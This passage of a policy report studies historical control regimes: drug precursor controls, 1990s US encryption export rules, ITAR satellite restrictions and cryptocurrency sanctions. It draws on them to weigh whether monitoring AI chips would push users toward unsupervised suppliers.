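The switch shows up in seized samples, because the mix of stronger and weaker types of methamphetamine depends on the chemicals used to make it. Cunningham's team found that samples of the stronger type in the United States fell by 62 per cent when Mexico tightened its controls in 2005, and by a further 40.5 per cent after import limits began that November. Weaker types became more common, so for a while producers who switched were selling a worse product. Giommoni thinks this could explain part of the fall in treatment admissions, even if no fewer people were using the drug.

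The drop in quality did not last. By 2019, the seized methamphetamine that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) profiled was made almost entirely from the newer inputs, and its purity averaged above 95 per cent. Three decades of controls had repeatedly interrupted the trade, but the drug was now purer than the one the first law had targeted.

Regulators now also face "designer precursors", chemicals that suppliers create to fall outside the lists of controlled substances. Monitoring depends on honest companies' records of lawful sales, but many designer precursors have no legitimate use, so there are no such records for them. According to *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply* (Martinez, 2026), these substitutes have blunted the effect of China's recent export controls on Mexican producers.

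### Did a precursor shortage reduce fentanyl deaths?

None of the studies in the 2025 review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. Mexican cartels make most of the American supply, largely from Chinese chemicals. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the fall to a major disruption in the illicit trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". If this is right, the disruption to precursor supplies has lasted longer than the one in 1995, even though traffickers had strong reasons to find a way round it.

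They rely partly on DEA figures showing that the purity of fentanyl powder dropped from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. They also looked at users' posts on Reddit. An earlier conference paper, *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, reports that the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads on Reddit's fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads over the next 16 months, a rise from 0.13 to 3.6 per cent. The third piece of evidence is that deaths also fell in Canada. The Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) explains that Canadian criminals make most of the country's fentanyl themselves, so pressure on Mexican cartels should not have affected them, but they too use Chinese precursors.

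Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the purity analysis region by region and reached a different conclusion. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the DEA's national purity figure doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen too. They rose by 9 per cent in the West but fell by 15 per cent in the South, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 45 per cent in the Midwest. Purity and deaths fell together in every region the following year, but many other things were also falling then. To show that such trends can correlate without one causing the other, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation and found a correlation of 0.63, well above the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported for purity.

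They also question the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer, so the peak may partly reflect what the agency chose to test. This seriously weakens the supply-shock argument, but it also weakens the regional test. If purity on the street never doubled in 2023, we can learn little from the fact that deaths didn't rise with it. The regional comparisons also cover only 15 and 12 months. Patients' urine provides a check that doesn't depend on police samples, and *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, a 2026 study from Chicago, also found concentrations falling.

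Other explanations also have problems. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) argues that two policies many people credit changed too little to explain a 50 per cent fall. These are wider access to the overdose-reversal drug naloxone and easier prescribing of a treatment called buprenorphine. For example, only about 9 per cent of pharmacies in an early study chose to stock over-the-counter naloxone. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so this assessment is not neutral, but its observation that deaths not involving fentanyl have stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018 is hard to dismiss. A general recovery from the pandemic, which Dasgupta and colleagues suggest as one cause, should have reduced those deaths too. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that stimulant deaths also fell, though many of those deaths involved fentanyl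 as well.

Slower changes probably contributed to the fall in overdose deaths. Fewer Americans now start on prescription opioids, and *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a 2022 model that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. Sellers have also mixed an animal tranquilliser into the drugs. Many users dislike it, and some say they take less as a result.

The link to China is the weakest part of the case. China and the United States reached a formal agreement on precursors in November 2023, several months after deaths began to fall, and critics doubt that Beijing did anything effective before June of that year. The DEA's 2025 assessment reported that many Mexican producers had trouble getting key precursors during 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* adds that the agency believed some Chinese suppliers had become wary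 of selling controlled precursors abroad. Given these dates, Chinese controls better explain why a shortage lasted than why it began.

Caulkins, who worked on the supply-shock paper, calls it a puzzle that traffickers have not found another source of precursors. The Inter-American Dialogue notes that the street price of fentanyl has not risen, although a shortage would normally raise it. Falling demand could explain this, and so could the drop in purity, since a buyer who pays the same for powder with less than half the fentanyl is paying more than twice as much for the drug itself. A supply disruption seems more likely than not, but nobody has yet shown that precursor controls caused it. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* warns that after the methamphetamine controls of the 2000s, availability and harm fell for some months and then rose substantially.

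### What decided the outcome

The effect of a control depended heavily on whether producers were using the chemical it covered. The 1989 Act covered the pure form of a chemical that heroin producers needed, and the large changes in price and purity followed. In 2005 the United States extended control to mixtures containing the same chemical, and Cunningham's team found no effect, apparently because producers rarely used mixtures. The extension may still have been worthwhile. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that it removed mixtures as an alternative before producers needed one, a benefit that a before-and-after study can't detect.

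The size of the producers also mattered. Limits on how much cold medicine one customer could buy did not affect large producers, who never bought their supplies in pharmacies. In 2007, Mexico closed a single company that it accused of illegally importing a precursor, and admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. After Mexico banned the precursor almost completely the following year, admissions fell by only 15 per cent in Mexico and did not fall measurably in Texas. These figures are Cunningham's and are subject to the doubts about the Mexican studies, and some producers had presumably already changed inputs by 2008. Still, the larger fall after the closure fits what happened in California in 1995, when the authorities also closed a company that supplied large producers.

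How long an effect lasted depended on how quickly a substitute appeared. Methamphetamine producers, who can change inputs and move their laboratories, usually recovered within two years. Cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternatives and can't easily move away from the crops, which may be why Cunningham found longer effects for those drugs, if those effects are real. Before American states restricted cold medicines, Mexican producers were already supplying around half of the country's methamphetamine, so they only had to send more.

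## Encryption export controls and the growth of foreign suppliers

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and American software companies warned that foreign customers would buy from foreign suppliers instead. Critics now give a similar warning about tracked AI chips. Encryption software was harder to contain than chemicals or chips because anyone with one copy could make many more at almost no cost.

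### Strong encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, American law classed most products with strong encryption as munitions. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged whether a sale would harm national security. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software much more freely if its encryption keys were only 40 bits long.

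There are 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at MIT used a single $83,000 computer to try them at more than 830,000 a second. Trying them all would have taken about 15 days, but the student found the right one in 8. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computer would need around 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key, the length available to American customers.

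The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of cryptography policy, gives two purposes for the rules: delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad and monitoring the products companies wanted to export. Companies had to approach the government before exporting, so officials learned in detail what each product could do.

The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Many companies did not want to market and support two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to everyone. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but far more Americans used the weaker one because they could download it.

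Officials struggled to apply rules written for weapons to software. PGP, a free email encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, had quickly spread around the world, and in 1993 the Customs Service began investigating its export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The State Department allowed exports of a book by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier with encryption code printed in it, but not of a disk containing the same code.

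### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order, an arrangement called key escrow. Export limits denied strong products to foreign customers, whereas key escrow let customers have strong encryption but built surveillance into it. This surveillance went much further than a location check on an AI chip, since the government could decrypt what people said.

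Hardly anyone wanted the Clipper chip. AT&T put it in a telephone security device that cost more than $1,000, and the government planned to buy 9,000 of the devices. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Clipper was defunct by 1996, according to the Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The high price probably put off buyers too, so we can't attribute the whole failure to key escrow.

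The researcher Matthew Blaze also found a technical weakness in Clipper that let users, with considerable effort, keep the encryption while avoiding the escrow. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer at the time, thinks the press has distorted this story. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes him pointing out that Blaze had not cast doubt on the security the chip gave its users. That is a fair defence of the encryption, but the escrow would still have missed the users most determined to avoid it.

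The administration then turned to software-based escrow, which *It Came From Planet Clipper* describes as the second phase of the policy, and tied it to exports. Under rules issued in 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength after a single review if the product allowed for recovery of the key. To encourage them to develop such products, the government let them export 56-bit encryption without key recovery for two years. Because companies could avoid the limits on strength by building in key recovery, it is hard to tell whether foreign customers who chose other suppliers were avoiding surveillance or the export limits.

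Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, consider four explanations for the end of key escrow: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court challenges, trouble in Congress, and industry's argument that escrow would hold back its growth abroad. They conclude that industry's argument was decisive. Their evidence includes interviews with a few participants about events some 25 years earlier; just over a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part. Even if they are right about what persuaded the government, few products with escrow ever reached the market, so nobody learned how many customers would have left because of it.

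### The loosening of 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had sued the State Department over the controls, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. Congress was also considering bills to relax the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee approved one in 1999, but it went no further.

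The administration acted first, announcing a much simpler system in September 1999 and publishing the new rules on 14 January 2000. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government would still review products before sale, receive reports after export, and require licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

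The US government had lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports but kept much of the monitoring. This was close to the thought experiment described earlier, in which a ban is lifted but the tracking stays in place. The industry's campaign against the rules faded after 2000, even though companies still had to submit products for review. This may mean that refusals, weak keys and delays had bothered companies and their customers much more than the government's knowledge of their products. The evidence is only suggestive, because the remaining requirements fell mostly on sellers, and many foreign buyers would not have noticed them.

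### Counting foreign products

The best-known evidence for displacement is a count of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard.

The researchers were updating a survey that an American security company had begun in 1993. They posted requests on specialist mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against encryption controls, paid for part of the work. This doesn't mean the products didn't exist, but the count depended partly on how hard people looked. Mexico's count, for example, rose from one product to six because the researchers found five from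 a single company.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the earlier survey during a new dispute, over laws that would force companies to build government access into their products. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter suggested about 600 products at his request, and the team found more through Wikipedia, app stores and general searches. The final list had 865 products, 546 of them foreign.

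Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list. The foreign total was about a third lower, even though the internet had grown enormously. Schneier and colleagues suggest that products had become easier to obtain across borders, so the world needed fewer of them. Neither survey claimed to be complete, so the fall is weak evidence that foreign suppliers had declined, and the earlier rise is also weak evidence that export controls had created them.

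Both surveys concluded that foreign products were about as good as American ones. Hoffman's team had examined some of the products, while Schneier's team relied on marketing material and on the fact that good cryptographers work all over the world. The National Research Council was more sceptical of an earlier survey, which Hoffman's team later updated. By 1996 that survey's compilers had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products themselves. The Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted keys one character long. But it had no reason to think comparable American security products were better on average.

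The surveys also don't measure market share, because they count each product once. Algeria's only entry in the 2016 list is free code for a small hobbyist circuit board, and it counts as much as a program with a hundred million users. Schneier and colleagues say the most widely used products are American. They expect a law forcing companies to build in access would mainly affect people who don't care enough about surveillance to switch, while clever criminals would easily find something else. If so, the few who switched could account for a large share of the risk.

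### Did the controls create foreign rivals?

Some foreign companies benefited from the controls. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a presidential advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in 10 per cent or less of its revenue by then, so the limits on American products had helped Brokat enter a much larger business. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended.

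The connection is weaker for other companies. Check Point, an Israeli company that Hoffman's team also presented as a competitor, led the market for firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic. But 45 per cent of its revenue in early 1999 came from the United States, where customers could legally buy strong American security products and so must have had other reasons to choose Check Point.

Hoffman's team quote advertisements from eight foreign companies that used American policy as a selling point. Seven mentioned export limits or weak keys. Only two, Cybernetica of Estonia and Utimaco of Germany, promised that their products had no back doors or escrow. This small sample suggests that export limits and weak keys put foreign customers off more than the prospect of surveillance did. But the advisory committee complained that foreign governments and security companies often told customers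 that all American encryption had a back door, which could hurt American sellers whose products had none.

The shift to foreign suppliers did not reach the general software market while the controls were strict. In 1996 the National Research Council wrote that foreign vendors had "yet to fill the void" left by American products. A study that year by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Most people bought a word processor or a spreadsheet for its main functions, and encryption was one feature among many. Companies reported losing particular sales, but the Council could not establish the size of the affected market, with estimates ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

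### SSLeay becomes a standard

The most important foreign substitute was SSLeay, a free program by two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson. It implemented SSL, a method for encrypting traffic between a browser and a website that Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s. American rules restricted exports of software that used SSL with strong encryption, but Netscape had published the specification, so Young and Hudson could write their own version and let anyone download it.

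In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security launched an Australian subsidiary and employed both men there to develop products for sale abroad. Hoffman and colleagues list RSA among several American companies that acquired foreign expertise and kept it abroad, outside the stricter American rules. Other programmers had already continued SSLeay under the name OpenSSL. By 2014 OpenSSL was the usual encryption software for Apache and nginx, the two server programs that together ran about two-thirds of active websites. Schneier and colleagues still listed it as Australian in 2016, though programmers in several countries had maintained it for years.

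Export controls gave a developer outside the United States a good reason to be the first to write a free version, SSLeay. They did not create the demand for it, and someone would probably have written one anyway. Once thousands of other programs relied on its successor, OpenSSL, developers had little reason to return to an American equivalent when the rules changed. A product count captures almost none of this displacement, because OpenSSL is only one of 865 entries.

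American officials could still read its code, as anyone could. But its success meant they could no longer decide who had strong encryption, and they lost the early look that a licence application would have given them.

### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of export controls could concede most of this because they wanted to delay the spread of encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that it would eventually spread. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so weakening their products weakened much of what people used. Much of the traffic that agencies intercepted was also unencrypted.

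The Council qualified this in two ways. Encryption wasn't widely used inside the United States either, so some of the delay came from customers who did not yet care about security. And the major powers, among the most important targets, already used practically unbreakable encryption of their own, so American agencies had no access to those communications for export controls to protect.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended relaxing the export controls but not abolishing them, because keeping some limits would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It also argued that if strict controls helped foreign companies grow, the US government would lose influence and find it harder to follow the state of commercial encryption, since foreign companies had no need to show it their products.

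The feared shift to foreign suppliers did not happen on a large scale in the 1990s, and American companies still dominated most of the software market afterwards. Supporters of the export controls can point to this in their defense. Critics can reply that the government relaxed the rules just before the shift would have come, when online commerce was making strong encryption essential. The evidence fits both accounts, but the critics' account seems at least as likely, because weak encryption was tolerable in a 1993 spreadsheet but would have been a serious problem for a bank's website by 2000.

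Buying a foreign product did not necessarily make a customer's messages harder for US intelligence to read. Some foreign products were poorly made, and the Commerce Department and NSA study found that customers, who could not test encryption themselves, sometimes chose foreign products that were weaker than labeled. The extreme example is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, some of which chose it as a neutral supplier. In 2020 the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA had secretly owned the company, for many years jointly with West German intelligence.

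For several years, the export controls of the early 1990s probably let the agencies read more than they could have without them. We can't say how much more, because the benefits are classified. The advantage depended on foreign substitutes being inconvenient, and it was shrinking quickly by the time the rules changed.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weakened products caused problems long after governments stopped requiring them. Websites and browsers had to support weak keys as well as strong ones to communicate with export versions. Programmers left that support in place after 2000, mostly because nobody had a pressing reason to remove it.

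In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker able to interfere with a connection could make some browsers and servers fall back on a weak, export-grade key, even though both supported much stronger encryption. The University of Michigan scanned servers and found that 36.7 per cent of those with certificates trusted by browsers were vulnerable, as were 9.6 per cent of the million most popular web domains. Researchers showed they could break one of the weak keys in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing.

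Logjam, a similar flaw in a different method of agreeing on keys, followed in May. About 8.4 per cent of the top million domains and 3.4 per cent of servers with trusted certificates would accept the weak keys, though an attacker also needed access to the victim's connection. Companies fixed most of the major browsers and websites fairly quickly.

The people at risk had stayed with ordinary products, so this was not displacement. Many were Americans whom the export rules were never supposed to affect. Their exposure is a separate harm of weakening a product for policy reasons, and it should count against the benefit of years of easier interception. A location check doesn't have to weaken a chip in this way, but engineers must maintain any mechanism they add to satisfy a rule for as long as the product is in use, which may be longer than the rule lasts.

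### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would help companies track their computers and help websites confirm their users' identities. This came closer to pure monitoring, because the number did not stop anyone from buying or using a chip.

Privacy groups feared that websites would use the number to track people across the internet, and within days they called for a boycott. Intel responded that it would ship the chips with the number switched off by default. In 2000 it said its next generation of processors would not have the feature.

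AMD, Intel's main rival, gave buyers a real alternative in mid-1999 when it released the Athlon, a processor that ran the same software and had no serial number. AMD gained customers over the following year, but the Athlon was also very fast and Intel had trouble making enough chips. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the serial number. The Pentium III sold in very large numbers anyway, and Intel abandoned the serial number before anyone could find out how many customers it would lose by keeping it.

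The case supports the first premise of the backfire argument, that some people mind being identified even when they are not being denied anything. It is less useful for predicting what an AI company would do, because home users, unlike cloud companies hoping for AI chips, got almost nothing in return for being identified.

### "ITAR-free" satellites

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the munitions rules that had covered encryption, produced a clearer example of companies avoiding American parts. In March 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites back under ITAR after a scandal over American satellite companies that had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. A satellite built in France could then need American permission for launch in China if it contained even one controlled American component.

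The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by developing a satellite without any such components, which it called "ITAR-free". The first, ChinaSat 6B, was launched on a Chinese rocket in 2007. Designing out a supplier in this way means changing a product so that it no longer needs parts that come with another government's conditions. It costs more than buying from another supplier, because engineers have to find and test a replacement for every part. But the cost is mostly a one-off, so the company has less reason to go back even if the rules are later relaxed.

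American industry groups blamed the rules for a collapse in market share. The Aerospace Industries Association said that the US share of world satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The Satellite Industry Association reported that American companies had around 40 per cent of manufacturing revenue in the middle of that decade. Unlike exports, manufacturing revenue includes satellites that the US government buys from American companies.

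Neither figure isolates the effect of the 1999 change. The first starts four years before the change, and in the meantime European manufacturers merged and improved, while demand for commercial satellites slumped after the dot-com boom. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, American space companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules, but that estimate comes from companies that wanted looser controls.

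Alcatel and Thales launched only a handful of ITAR-free satellites, mostly for customers who wanted to use cheaper Chinese rockets. These were too few to explain most of the fall in American market share. Other customers may have avoided American manufacturers because licences were slow and uncertain, without needing a satellite free of American parts. Both groups were mainly avoiding denial, or the risk of it, and we have no example of a buyer who would have accepted the licence conditions but objected to the paperwork.

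In 2013 the State Department reached an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, an American electronics company, over unauthorised exports that included parts for Chinese satellites. Thales found that its redesign still included some controlled components that it had believed were free of the rules, and it stopped offering the ITAR-free model. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list but kept its ban on sending them to China.

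## Cryptocurrency rules and the move to less supervised services

Alcatel needed years of engineering to build a satellite without American parts, whereas someone who dislikes the rules at one cryptocurrency service can often move to another within minutes, at almost no cost. If cheap substitutes are enough to make monitoring backfire, monitoring should have backfired in cryptocurrency. However, most of the measures researchers have studied there were sanctions, seizures and bans, so the evidence on denying access is stronger than the evidence on monitoring.

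### What regulators can see

A blockchain is a record of every payment in a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin or ether. Thousands of computers keep copies of the record, and anyone can read it. Payments go from one address to another. An address works like an account number with no name attached, so an investigator can follow money for years without learning whose it is.

An exchange is a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Most large economies legally require exchanges to check their customers' identities, and exchanges' records connect cryptocurrency addresses to names. Governments can also put pressure on exchanges. *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can stop a blockchain transfer the way a bank can block a payment, but that exchanges still need users and access to ordinary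 currency. International anti-money-laundering standards cover exchanges, though countries apply them unevenly, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM.

A mixer pools deposits from many people and later pays the same amounts out to new addresses, so observers of the blockchain can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Mixers hide people better when more people use them. If 1,000 people have each put in one ether, an observer has one chance in 1,000 of guessing the owner of a given withdrawal. Criminals use mixers to launder money, but people also have lawful reasons to use them, since otherwise anyone who knows your address can see what you receive and spend.

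### Hydra, Garantex and Grinex

On 5 April 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on two Russian-run services, Hydra and Garantex. Hydra was the largest darknet market, a hidden online marketplace for drugs and stolen data. German police seized its servers at the same time, and payments to it fell to zero. Payments to Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated from Moscow, rose from an average of $620.8 million a month in the four months before the sanctions to $1.3 billion a month from then until October.

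These figures come from Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis, and appear in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Chainalysis attributes the difference to Russia not enforcing American sanctions, which gave Garantex's mostly Russian users almost no reason to leave. But the sanctions probably didn't cause the growth. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and many Russians were losing access to Western banks and payment cards. *Crypto crime hits record $20B in 2022, report shows* quotes Chainalysis as saying that most of the activity was "likely Russian users using a Russian exchange".

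Other darknet markets expanded after Hydra was shut down, according to *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, an account by TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company.

Garantex had also left a supervised country. Its founders registered it in Estonia but moved its operations to Moscow in 2019. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022 because of serious failings in its controls against money laundering, and Garantex kept operating without one. The move looks like a response to monitoring, although Garantex also had other reasons to be in Moscow, as a Russian exchange with Russian customers.

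On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million. Within days, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were promoting Grinex, an almost identical exchange in Kyrgyzstan. Grinex had been incorporated in December 2024, three months before the seizure. To replace their frozen balances, former Garantex customers received credit on Grinex in A7A5, a digital token tied to the rouble.

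Outsiders could see the move on the public blockchain, which records payments whether or not the service is supervised. TRM Labs used it to find that Garantex's addresses had begun moving funds into A7A5 in January 2025. The chance of seeing those who move (q2 in the earlier formula) was therefore well above zero. AI has no such public record, so nobody could watch a training run move from one cloud company to another in this way.

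Britain and the United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, and it suspended operations in April 2026 after a $13.74 million theft that it blamed on Western intelligence agencies, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In May 2026 Britain extended its sanctions to several more exchanges. In October, KuCoin became the third major exchange that month to restrict users in Russia and Belarus, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Some of those users will presumably turn to Russian services that share no information with Western authorities. If so, refusing customers by nationality will have moved ordinary users, along with any criminals among them, out of those authorities' view.

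### The record totals for 2025

Estimates of cryptocurrency payments to sanctioned entities have risen sharply, but they may not measure displacement. Chainalysis estimates that sanctioned entities received $104 billion in 2025, 694 per cent more than in 2024, out of at least $154 billion in illicit payments, according to Asia Times. DL News' *How a Russian stablecoin drove a 400% surge in sanction-dodging crypto activity* reports that TRM Labs puts the sanctioned part at $93 billion, of which $72 billion involved the stablecoin A7A5. TRM Labs' total for all illicit payments is $158 billion, which PISM gives, apparently by mistake, as the volume related to sanctions.

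Much of the rise comes from the way analysts count. Chainalysis labels an address illicit if it belongs to a sanctioned entity, so when a government sanctions a large payment network, the network's ordinary transactions are added to the illicit total. The same thing happened in 2022, when Chainalysis reported a record $20.3 billion. Axios' *Sanctions fuel boom in illicit crypto activity* (2023) attributed the record mostly to new sanctions and reported that volumes had fallen in nearly every other category of crime. TRM Labs likewise says that not all A7A5 activity is an attempt to avoid sanctions.

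The totals also grow in hindsight as analysts identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion a year after first publishing it. Cryptocurrency as a whole has grown too, and Transparency International U.S. (2026) notes that TRM Labs found illicit activity falling as a share of all cryptocurrency activity in 2025. None of these figures is enough to infer how many people a rule caused to move.

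### How far the use of Tornado Cash fell

Tornado Cash is a mixer that no company runs. Its developers released it in 2019 as a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 2020 they gave up the power to change the contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Its websites went offline and some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved it, but the contracts kept running.

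*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity on the Ethereum blockchain before and after the sanctions, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of 72 per cent. The number of new addresses using the mixer also fell and stayed low. The researchers had not expected use to fall to zero even if everyone obeyed, because the sanctions applied mainly to Americans.

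Other estimates of the fall range from 68 to 97 per cent. The lowest is Chainalysis's, for incoming funds in the first 30 days. The highest is for daily transactions and comes from *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), a University of Cambridge analysis. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that activity on each of three blockchains fell by more than 90 per cent within a month. Mixers would probably have lost customers even without the sanctions, because cryptocurrency prices had collapsed earlier in 2022 and the large exchange FTX failed that November. Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

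The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the mixer, which matters because a larger pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that many people withdrew immediately but that balances then recovered. Balances ended near or above their old peaks in every pool except the one for the largest deposits. Wu and Bear also found that deposits exceeded withdrawals. But Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and were still shrinking in 2025.

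That is hard to reconcile with their own data. Every deposit in a given pool is the same size, so subtracting the number of withdrawals from the number of deposits shows how much remains. Their counts up to June 2025 imply that the Ethereum pools still held about 148,000 ether, more than twice what a loss of two-thirds would have left. The New York study is probably closer to the truth. Tornado Cash had far fewer users after the sanctions but still worked as a mixer.

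Tornado Cash also depended on companies, even though none of them ran it. Ethereum relies on firms called builders to assemble transactions into the blocks of its blockchain. Brownworth and colleagues found no sign that builders as a group were excluding Tornado Cash, but some large ones stopped including its transactions after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Those blocks tended to pay lower fees, so the study concluded that the builders still including the transactions were acting on principle rather than for money.

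The effect of sanctions in 2022 seems to have depended more on where users, and the companies they relied on, were located than on whether a company ran the service. A centralised exchange in Moscow doubled its business, while decentralised software that nobody could switch off lost most of its users. PISM, however, judges that sanctions work better on centralised services than on decentralised ones.

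### After the delisting

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that unchangeable smart contracts are not property that the Treasury can block under sanctions law, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no revival in its use in their weekly figures up to June, although their abstract mentions a limited one.

Three months is a short time, and using or developing a mixer still carried legal risk. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of Tornado Cash's founders of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on more serious charges. Many privacy-minded users had also found another service by then. According to Wu and Bear, Railgun handled about 70 per cent of transactions among the three main Ethereum privacy services in 2025, and Tornado Cash handled 25 per cent.

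Since May 2023, Railgun has compared deposits with lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, and rejected any that match. Users can later prove that their money passed this check without revealing their other transactions. Many people who wanted privacy moved to Railgun, which does more screening than Tornado Cash, because they wanted exchanges and business partners to accept their money. Similarly, a neocloud that installs tracking software to get Nvidia chips accepts monitoring in return for access.

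### Do identity checks sort users by risk?

Even a rule that drives few people away can sort users between services by risk. Suppose that 98 of every 100 customers of a supervised exchange accept an identity check, and that the two who leave include the only criminal. Half of those who leave are then criminals, and the risk-weighted share of customers that moves is much larger than 2 per cent. Overseers who can monitor the unsupervised service know where to concentrate their efforts. Otherwise, they can no longer monitor the customer who posed the greatest risk.

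In the 60 days before the sanctions on the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, illicit money made up only 0.3 per cent of incoming funds at other centralised exchanges and a much larger share at Garantex, according to CoinGeek's account of the Chainalysis figures. Garantex also received 11.6 per cent of the funds sent from ransomware addresses, which are used by gangs that lock victims' computers and demand payment. Identity checks at other exchanges may have pushed these criminals towards Garantex, but many spoke Russian and might have chosen a Moscow exchange anyway.

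There is little evidence that identity checks drove away large numbers of ordinary users. Binance, the largest exchange, made them compulsory for all customers in August 2021 and remained the largest for years afterwards. This is only weak evidence, because the market was growing fast. Binance's checks also may not have been very strict, since it admitted in 2023 that it had broken American anti-money-laundering law.

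The evidence from Tornado Cash is more detailed, but it concerns the effect of sanctions. Wu and Bear found that about 14 per cent of depositors before the sanctions had got their funds from centralised exchanges, which check identities, compared with fewer than 3 per cent afterwards. The share whose funds came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76 to 95 per cent. They conclude that legitimate users left and criminals adapted.

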